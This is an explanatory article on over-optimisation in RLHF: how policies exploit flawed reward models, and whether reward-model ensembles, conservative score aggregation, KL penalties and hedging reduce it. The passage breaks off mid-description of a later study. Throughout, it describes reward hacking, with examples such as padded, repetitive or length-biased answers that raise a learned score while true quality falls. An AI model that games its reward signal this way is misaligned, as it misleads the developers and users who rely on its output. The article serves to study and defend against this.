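# Reward-model ensembles and the aggregation of noisy human ratings as defences against over-optimisation

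## How reward models learn from human ratings, and how optimising them goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. People called raters compare responses, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to give responses a numerical score. The language model, called the policy, then trains to produce responses that score well. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

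The learned score only approximates quality. If a model is trained hard enough to raise the score, the score usually keeps rising while quality, by any better measure, stalls or falls. This is called over-optimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some of the gap between score and quality arises because the reward model generalises imperfectly from a limited number of comparisons. The rest, called annotation-driven divergence, comes from mistakes in the ratings.

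Many proposed defences combine several fallible judgements: the scores of several reward models (an ensemble), the labels of several raters, or the verdicts of people and AI systems together. Averaging reduces errors that differ from one judgement to the next but not errors that all the judgements share, so how well these defences work depends largely on where the errors come from.

### From a pair of responses to a score

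A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, though the early projects varied this format. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked raters to pick the best of four responses, because people had struggled to give consistent absolute scores. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time. This is efficient because one ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs.

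To get from choices to scores, developers assume that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a rater choosing response 2 over response 1 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

p = sigmoid(r₂ − r₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₂ − r₁)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Equal rewards give p = 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2.20 gives 0.90. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written reference summaries.

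The reward model itself is typically a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with a single numerical output. For each comparison, training minimises the loss

−log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores response 2 higher than response 1 by 2.20. If the rater also chose response 2, the loss is 0.11 and the gradient on the gap is 0.1. If the rater chose response 1, the loss is 2.30 and the gradient is 0.9 in the other direction. A label that contradicts the model therefore moves the gap nine times as much as one that agrees with it, and the two effects cancel when one label in ten contradicts the model. Training thus fits the gap to the raters' observed choices, and the loss has no term for whether those choices were right.

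### Optimising the score

The simplest way to use a reward model requires no further training. In best-of-n, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The usual measure of how strong is the KL distance (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the optimised policy and its starting point, which is the average, over responses from the optimised policy, of the log of how much more likely each has become. For best-of-n the standard formula is

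KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. For n = 64 this gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. Because of the logarithm, extra distance gets expensive quickly: reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 responses per prompt. The formula is strictly an upper bound, as the proofs in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) show. The extreme case makes this obvious. If a policy can only ever give one answer, drawing it 64 times and keeping the best changes nothing, and the true distance is zero.

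The main alternative is to change the policy's weights by reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO generates responses, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely in many small steps. Left alone it can carry the policy a very long way from where it began, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

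Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs. At that setting, the penalty lowers a response's score by 0.05 × ln 10 ≈ 0.115 if the response is ten times as likely under π as under π₀. The penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained.

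*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of why defences against over-optimisation are needed. A prompt has three possible responses, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The policy produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the worst one 2% of the time. The reward model ranks the first two correctly but gives its top score to the worst one because of an irrelevant feature. This reward model looks fine on ordinary samples. Applying best-of-n to these numbers raises average quality from 0.74 at n = 1 to a peak of 0.84 at n = 4, because at first it mainly replaces mediocre responses with good ones. By n = 100, the worst response appears among the candidates 87% of the time and is chosen whenever it appears, so average quality falls to 0.47.

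Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with real raters. They trained a series of policies against one of their earlier reward models, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked raters to compare the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the raters' choices. The researchers also found that their larger final reward model was biased towards longer summaries, a flaw of the kind that could cause such a decline. When an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The raters were less biased towards length, so most of the bias came from the reward model itself.

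### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's measurements

Mapping the whole curve with human raters would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy while tracking both the proxy and gold scores. Most later experiments on ensembles use this design.

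The gold score rose and then fell, and two simple curves described it. With d standing for the square root of the KL distance,

- best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the penalty weight above). Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at the start and β is how fast the improvement decays. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero, no better than the unoptimised policy, at twice that d, meaning four times the KL distance. The reinforcement-learning curve takes longer to come down: it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran n up to 60,000, where the formula held, so at least that curve was a real prediction.

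Their table of sample answers shows the kind of results behind the averages. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, though, and best-of-30,000 returned a definition of a pothole with a gold score of 0.55. That is higher than the score for the correct answer, "A sponge", so the gold model is clearly an imperfect judge too.

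With data held constant, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size, so larger proxies reached a higher peak gold score. More data also helped, although proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many fresh comparisons helped substantially. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance as the smaller policy's, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

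In these runs, the KL penalty didn't improve the gold score available at any given KL distance. It made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, which halting training sooner would also do. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their settings. If it holds, the penalty limits over-optimisation without making the reward model more accurate, so methods that do improve the reward model could still help.

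Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy on comparisons directly. The formula fits these methods well, though a plain quadratic in d fits about equally well. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the peak gold score for best-of-n grows in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the full range of their experiment, raises the square root of log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. Their theory also implies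 that the KL distance a developer can safely allow grows with log M, so a small dataset supports only light optimisation.

One more piece of Gao and colleagues' analysis bears on everything that follows. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise, and the expected gain in gold score is a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy score:

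variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

With equal variances, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of real quality, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Since it did fall in their experiments, simple noise can't have been the only cause. They attributed most of the decline to responses unlike any in the training data, where a pattern the proxy had learned, such as "longer is better", no longer held.

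### Three kinds of rating error

The ratings in Gao and colleagues' study contained no errors, because the gold model defined the right answer. They name this as the study's main limitation, since it leaves out a second source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between what raters mark as better and what people want. Human ratings go wrong for at least three reasons.

The first is random error, which occurs when a rater misreads, gets tired, or has to call a near-tie. The clearest evidence comes from asking the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same response only 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small and the question rather personal (how an assistant should use what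 it remembers about a user), so the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight.

Raters can also disagree legitimately. In an example from Stiennon and colleagues, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 writes about her dread of shopping for a wedding dress. One summary conveys the general situation but wrongly says she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but misses most of the point. Four raters chose the first and three the second. They could have weighed accuracy against coverage differently without any of them making a mistake. The Bradley-Terry model turns a 4–3 split into a reward gap of 0.29, about the same as it would assign to two nearly identical summaries that raters found hard to tell apart.

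The third kind of mistake is one that raters share. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on 60,000 comparisons and got what they called "smart copiers", models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Raters preferred these summaries to the human-written references. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't tell them to penalise copying, and some raters seem to have checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues later wrote that raters had judged the project's summaries good but the researchers found them fairly poor.

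Agreement rates, the usual summary of rating quality, mix these three together. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) give 60 to 75% as the typical range, and they flipped 25% of their labels to imitate it when they tested ensembles. The low end needs care because one study they cite, by Ziegler and colleagues, measured 60% agreement among the paper's own authors on four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%. For two-way choices, Stiennon and colleagues report 72% agreement between raters, and Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group.

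Agreement rates in newer papers are not much higher. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement on 300 pairs. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Chance-corrected agreement was highest on law and regulation and lowest on the arts, which suggests that a fair part of the disagreement there was about taste.

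If there is always a right answer and two raters err independently at rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 72% agreement implies that each errs about 17% of the time. (By the same formula, flipping 25% of labels corresponds to raters who agree only 62.5% of the time, so it is a fairly harsh simulation.) As a rough check on the independence assumption, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone, including the researchers, made independent errors at 17%, the majority vote should raise it to about 78%. So a large share of the disagreement in that project probably was random error, and averaging removed it about as well as theory allows. Discussion helped even more, with researchers agreeing about 95% of the time after talking a comparison over.

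None of these numbers can detect a shared mistake, because raters who are wrong together count as agreeing.

### What random flips do, and what a shared bias does

Take the cleanest version of random error, symmetric noise, in which a fixed share of labels flips regardless of content. Suppose a careful rater would prefer response 2 with probability 0.9, and a quarter of all labels then flip. The recorded preference for response 2 is

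0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

The true reward gap is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. A reward model trained on the flipped labels learns a gap of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which is less than half the true gap but has the same sign.

| True preference | With 25% of labels flipped | True reward gap | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.745 | 4.60 | 1.07 |

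Any flip rate below one half leaves the sign of the reward gap unchanged, because the noise moves each probability towards 0.5 but not past it. Large gaps shrink the most, and no gap can exceed 1.10, so an excellent response and a merely good one end up with similar leads over a bad one. With unlimited data, this would hardly affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. It would affect PPO somewhat, because the KL penalty is larger relative to the shrunken rewards.

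The damage is larger in real datasets, which are finite. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison. With one label, the chance of recording the wrong winner in the example rises from 10% to 30%. Even with five labels and a majority vote, it rises from 0.9% to 16%. To separate the two responses as reliably as before, a developer would need about nine times as many labels on that pair, and at least four times as many on a close one. Pooling evidence across similar pairs helps a reward model, but where there is little evidence it will fit some of the flipped labels and score certain kinds of response too highly. Optimisation then favours those responses. Best-of-n with a large n picks the highest score among thousands, so an overestimated response is more likely to be chosen than an equally good one with an accurate score.

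Aouad and colleagues' results with noisy labels are consistent with this. They drew labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them, and the square-root-of-log trend still held, though with a somewhat looser fit. They suggest that noisy data needs more comparisons before the noise averages out. Methods that weight raters by reliability or correct the loss for a known flip rate aim instead to make better use of the same labels.

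A bias that raters share shifts the gap between two answers' scores, whereas random flips only shrink it. Suppose a short, accurate answer deserves a lead of 0.5 over a long, padded one, but raters' general preference for length adds 1.0 to the padded answer's score. The recorded gap is then −0.5, and raters choose the padded answer 62% of the time. Adding ten thousand more raters with the same preference would only make the 62% estimate more precise. Five reward models trained on their labels would all learn to score the padded answer higher, so disagreement between the models would not reveal the problem. Optimisation then makes the error worse, since a policy trained on this score can keep adding length well beyond anything the raters saw.

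## Five reward models trained on noisy labels: the first test of ensembles against over-optimisation

Reward models trained on the same ratings share the raters' consistent mistakes, but their other mistakes can differ because each model starts training from different random numbers and ends up scoring slightly differently. Coste and colleagues were the first to test whether those differences help against over-optimisation in language models. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, a quarter of which were deliberately mislabelled, and combined the five scores into one. Over-optimisation mostly disappeared when they used a cautious rule to combine the scores.

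### Five copies that differ only in their random seed

The experiment follows Gao and colleagues' design but uses open models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of language models built for research. The reward models came from the same family and had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on real human comparisons. It came from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback.

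The policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. Coste and colleagues kept one copy of these labels unchanged and flipped 25% of the labels in a second copy. They then trained each reward model on the whole dataset for five epochs.

The five members of an ensemble shared the same pretrained starting point, data and training settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Training each member on its own subset of the data would have made them more diverse, but the researchers decided against it because reward models trained on less data are less accurate. All five members were therefore trained on the same wrong labels. If a flipped label shifted every member's scores in the same direction, comparing those scores could not reveal the error, so the ensemble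 could help only with errors that affected its members to different degrees.

Even these small differences mattered. In the runs without label noise, the 44-million-parameter reward model that was worst at predicting held-out labels didn't over-optimise under best-of-n, while some of the more accurate ones did. So a developer who trains a single reward model can't tell from the usual accuracy check whether it is exploitable.

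### Three rules for combining the scores

Suppose k reward models give a response the scores r₁ to rₖ. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning these into one number:

- mean: m = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k
- worst case: min(r₁, …, rₖ)
- uncertainty-weighted: m − λ × (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − m)²

The sum in the last rule, divided by k, is the variance of the scores, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. Take λ = 0.5 and two responses, X and Y:

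| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.004 | 2.00 |
| Y | 5, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 2.06 | 1.17 |

Y has a higher mean than X only because of one very high score. X scores higher under the other two rules, which are both forms of conservative aggregation.

The rules also differ in how much a policy gains by exploiting a single member. Under the mean, each extra point from one member adds 0.2 to the combined score, however far that member's score is from the others. Under the minimum, an extra point from the highest-scoring member adds nothing. Under the uncertainty-weighted rule, it raises the combined score only while that member's score is less than 1/(2λ) above the mean, which is 1 point when λ = 0.5. Beyond that, the variance penalty grows faster than the mean. Y's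 top score is 2.8 above the mean, so cutting it from 5 to 3 would raise Y's combined score from 1.17 to 1.57.

The minimum overestimates a response only if all five members do. However, a single member that underestimates a good response is enough to give it too low a score.

Coste and colleagues took these rules from earlier work on robust optimisation and reinforcement learning, and chose λ by experiment. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules follow from one formula:

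combined score = −β log( average of e^(−r/β) )

A small β gives the low scores most of the weight and brings the result close to the minimum, while a large β brings it close to the mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces exactly to the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. Y's scores are lopsided, so the full formula gives Y 1.65, whereas the uncertainty-weighted rule gives 1.17.

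The gap grows quickly with a stronger penalty. At λ = 1, the uncertainty-weighted rule gives Y a score of 0.14, well below the lowest score any member gave it, which is hard to justify. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the weight of the KL penalty used in training, which would remove the need to tune λ. They add that a developer could scale β up or down. But with the KL penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues recommended, λ would be 50 and Y would score about −101, while the full formula would give it 1.02, practically the lowest member score. So the uncertainty-weighted rule looks unsafe at weak KL penalties unless the members agree closely. Five members also give only a rough estimate of the variance, with a typical error that Hahami and colleagues put at about 71%.

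### Results with best-of-n

Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 instructions, which corresponds to a maximum KL distance of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter reward models and clean labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for their five members used singly. With 25% of labels flipped, the gain was about 75% (the paper's abstract says up to 70%). Neither the minimum nor the uncertainty-weighted rule led to over-optimisation in either condition. The mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but its final score was still well above that of a single reward model.

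These percentages depend on where the reward scale's zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the response chosen by the uncertainty-weighted rule had a higher gold score than a single reward model's choice on 58.2% of instructions, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 57.8% for the mean. The differences between the rules are within the spread across reward models, so most of the benefit at this size came from averaging. The same was true of the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, where the mean won 72.3% of the time and the uncertainty-weighted rule 73.8%.

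### Results with reinforcement learning

The choice of rule mattered more under PPO. With 7-million-parameter reward models and noisy labels, the mean won only 50.8% of comparisons with a single reward model, while the uncertainty-weighted rule won 59.0%. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the figures were 56.2% and 63.1%. However, results also varied more across reward models under PPO, with a spread of three to four percentage points.

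Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced over-optimisation under PPO but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered its final gold score. For a response that has become ten times as likely, the weaker penalty subtracts 0.023 from the score and the stronger one subtracts 0.46, so the weaker one leaves the policy much more room to improve.

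PPO probably needs the KL penalty as well because it moves the policy much further than best-of-n does. Many PPO runs approached a KL distance of 150, compared with 8.4 for best-of-n, although the two estimates aren't directly comparable. Far from the training data, five nearly identical reward models are more likely to be wrong in the same direction, and no rule for combining them can fix that. The penalty limits how often the policy gets that far from the data.

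Within this set-up, ensembles kept their advantage when the researchers flipped 35% of the labels, when they varied the number of comparisons, and when they extended PPO from 3,000 steps to 10,000 with the 0.01 penalty. Ensembles also added to the gains from larger reward models and more data. Going from three members to four helped noticeably, while four and five performed about the same. Most reasonable values of λ worked.

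### Disagreement during training

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance of the five scores during PPO, using λ = 0.1. This gives some insight into why the mean does worse.

| Labels | Variance at the start | Change when optimising the mean | Change with the uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Low | Almost triples | Small increase |
| 25% flipped | Much higher | Rises about 2.5 times | Rises about 20% |

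Flipped labels made the members disagree more from the start, even though all were trained on the same flips. This suggests that each training run fitted the wrong labels somewhat differently, and an ensemble can detect that kind of error. When the policy was trained on the members' mean score, it moved towards responses that some members scored much higher than others did. Coste and colleagues give the natural interpretation that the policy was exploiting whichever member scored a response too high.

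The low variance under the uncertainty penalty is less informative by itself, because the penalty directly rewards low variance. A policy could avoid the penalty by finding responses that all five reward models overrate equally. The gold score stayed high while the variance stayed low, which rules this out here.

One sample instruction asked for the closest airport to Seattle. After PPO with a single reward model, the policy named the right airport but then wrote six sentences beginning "It is a major hub for". With the uncertainty-weighted rule, the answer was less repetitive but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. With the minimum, the answer placed it 43 miles away. The airport is actually about 14 miles south of the city. The ensembles reduced the repetition, which some reward models rewarded more than others, but a small reward model can do little to detect a wrong distance,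 and five of them together can do no better.

### How far the result reaches

Random flips are a simplification, but they seem to capture an important feature of human ratings, their inconsistency. In experiments for *AlpacaFarm*, policies trained on real raters' comparisons got better and then worse as optimisation continued. Policies trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt showed no such decline over the same range. The decline returned when the simulation used 13 different AI raters and added random flips. The labels differed mainly in consistency. The error of one label against the majority of three others was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy simulation and only 0.10 for GPT-4. Coste and colleagues also found over-optimisation hard to observe under best-of-n when the labels were clean.

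So label inconsistency itself contributes to over-optimisation, and the 25% noise condition is a fair test of that part of the problem. But the condition doesn't include any pattern in the mistakes, and real mistakes probably cluster, for instance on long technical answers that raters don't have time to check. Where they cluster, there are too few correct labels on similar pairs to outweigh the wrong ones, and a different random seed won't change that.

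*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors average out to zero, the expected gold score approaches the best achievable one at a rate of 1/√n, where n here is the number of members. Quadrupling the ensemble from five to twenty would halve the remaining shortfall. If the members share a bias, the policy instead converges on whatever the biased average scores highest, and adding members only makes that outcome more reliable. The plateau at four or five members in Coste and colleagues' results is consistent with a large shared bias, but it is weak evidence for one, because even with fully independent errors, going from four members to five would reduce the shortfall by only about 11%.

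Using more varied members isn't guaranteed to prevent over-optimisation either, at least when their scores are averaged. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, in which the reward was the average verdict of four language models from different families, one of them the policy itself. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average verdict kept rising. The experiment didn't include taking the minimum or penalising disagreement, which Coste and colleagues' results suggest trying.

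The experiment also depends on the gold reward model to define the right answer. If that model has learned an error from its own raters, a policy that exploits the error appears to improve. A preference for length is one plausible example. The human and simulated raters in *AlpacaFarm* both preferred longer outputs, and best-of-16 roughly doubled the average length of responses, from 278 to 570 characters. If the gold model inherited that preference, the experiment could detect padding as a fault only once the gold model began to penalise it. The conclusion that over-optimisation disappears therefore applies to the gap between small reward models and a larger one, but the experiment didn't test the gap between the larger one and what people want.

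Coste and colleagues asked for replications with other models and for tests in which developers keep retraining the reward model on new responses. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) did some of the replication with OPT, another family of open models, using the lowest of three scores as the ensemble's reward. They again found over-optimisation with a single reward model and better results with ensembles, but they used the same type of instructions and another gold model in place of people.

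Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining over four rounds in nearly the same set-up. In each round, the gold model labelled fresh responses from the latest policy, and a new reward model learned from these labels. Averaging all the reward models so far did not significantly improve on using only the newest. Training one reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at KL distances between 50 and 200. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, taking the mean or the minimum across models worked nearly as well by the fourth round.

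The comparison with the original experiment is confounded because the ensemble members came from different rounds, and the older ones had not been trained on the newer policy's responses. Still, it suggests that a developer who can collect new labels should do that first. New labels can correct an error that every existing reward model shares, which combining the existing scores in a new way can't do.

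### Choosing how hard to optimise

A developer with only one reward model could instead stop optimising before quality declines. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this hedging. Their method starts by replacing each response's score with its percentile u among the policy's responses, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The percentile of a best-of-n winner has density n uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. If q(u) is the average true quality at each percentile, the expected quality of the winner is

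∫ q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1

and the developer picks the n that maximises it. In the paper's toy example, quality peaks around the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. On a scale where the best possible response has quality 1, the formula gives 0.19 for a random response, 0.68 for n = 12 or 13, and 0.32 by n = 80.

A softer variant of best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with odds that rise exponentially with its score. A single setting moves the method between a uniformly random choice and ordinary best-of-n. This lets a developer use a large n without always returning the top-scoring candidate.

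Khalaf and colleagues tested both on Coste and colleagues' data, using 44-million-parameter reward models, between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and four random seeds. Over-optimisation was stronger with 25% of labels flipped and with fewer comparisons. Where it occurred, the tuned soft variant matched the peak quality of best-of-n and then stayed nearly level as n increased. Some reward models were misleading from the start, so the best setting ignored them and returned a random response. In a few runs, quality stayed flat or fell at first and recovered only at large n, so stopping at the first decline could have been a mistake.

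Hedging limits the effect of the reward model's errors but doesn't correct them. Its best result is therefore the peak of that model's curve, while an ensemble can produce a better curve. A developer could use both, but the experiments cover only single reward models, so they don't show how much hedging would add to an ensemble.

The method also needs true quality scores for a sample of responses. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from an AI judge or a larger reward model. That seems reasonable for errors that only the small reward model makes. But if the judge has the same bias as the small model, the calibration will lead to too much optimisation.

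### A claim that caution can backfire

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that conservative training can make later over-optimisation worse. Unlike in "conservative aggregation", the word "conservative" here refers to how strongly a first stage of training keeps the policy close to its starting point, before a second stage optimises it against an ensemble.

The first stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Sahoo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way with three values of β, where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the original model. They then trained each version on GSM8K problems, using as the reward the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, each trained on a different random resample of general chat comparisons. They measured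 true quality by the share of correct answers.

They measured damage by dividing the learned score and accuracy each by its starting value, then adding up the gap over all the steps where the scaled learned score was higher. The total was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38. Disagreement between the reward models also increased, from 1.80 to 2.09.

This is thin evidence for a general rule, because it comes from three settings and one model family, with no reported repeats. The paper reports the trend as statistically significant, but three numbers fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The strength of the KL penalty in the second stage also depended on β, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the first stage from that of the second.

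The damage measure also has problems. For most of training the gap was negative, meaning that accuracy had grown relatively more than the learned score, the opposite of over-optimisation. In the β = 0.31 run the gap fell as low as minus three million. The formula would give roughly that value if measured accuracy started at zero and later reached 36%, because it would then divide by a tiny constant. If so, the low damage at that setting may be partly an artefact.

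The measurements don't support the proposed explanation that a larger β makes the policy's responses less varied and so easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. Variety was almost the same at all three settings, at 0.81 to 0.82, and it rose slightly during the second stage for the most conservative policy. The mathematical argument doesn't support the explanation either, because the proof in the appendix shows variety increasing with β, which contradicts the paper's proposition that it decreases.

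It is still plausible that staying close to the original policy in one stage of training doesn't guarantee safety in the next, when the policy faces a different reward model. But this worry has little bearing on Coste and colleagues' main result, because the second stage optimised the mean rather than either of the two conservative rules.

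## Twenty-five reward models from different pretraining runs: the errors an ensemble shares

Coste and colleagues' five reward models all came from one pretrained model, so they shared whatever it had learned, or failed to learn, in pretraining. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five models from scratch to test how much this matters. They also used real human comparisons for two of their three tasks, where Coste and colleagues had used labels from a gold model. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those with shared pretraining, and both did better than single reward models. But none of the ensembles got rid of over-optimisation, because even reward models with different pretraining made some of the same mistakes.

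### An earlier warning about shared pretraining

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already found problems with ensembles that share a pretrained model. They wanted to save raters' time, since 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each take more than four years of full-time work. Rating a pair of responses on which the ensemble's members disagree should provide more information than rating a pair on which they agree. Choosing pairs to rate by how much the members disagree is a form of active learning.

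Gleave and Irving fine-tuned every ensemble member from the same 417-million-parameter model. Each member got a new random final layer and its own random half of the comparisons, which came from the Reddit summary dataset that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. At each step, the method drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the human label for the pair the members disagreed on most, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen pairs.

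Gleave and Irving ran a second experiment to find the reason. They trained one model on all the comparisons and used it to generate the labels, so they knew the true preference probability for every pair and could check whether an ensemble's members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated (when it gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, the summary won about 70% of the time), but disagreement among its members was a poor guide to its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from a single pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several.

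### Reward models that agree until someone optimises against them

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) using T5, a family of language models from Google. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text used for training. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. From these they could build two kinds of five-member ensemble. A pretraining ensemble takes one reward model from each pretraining run, while a fine-tuning ensemble takes all five from the same run, as Coste and colleagues did.

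There were three tasks:

- summarising Reddit posts, using Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons
- replying helpfully in a dialogue, using human comparisons of an assistant's replies
- summarising documents accurately, using reward models that check whether one text follows from another.

To measure quality, the researchers used a larger T5 reward model trained on the same ratings as the small ones. Because the larger model might share the small ones' mistakes, they also used an AI judge, Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those ratings. PaLM 2 compared each pair of responses eight times in each order, and the researchers took the majority verdict. No human raters judged the final outputs.

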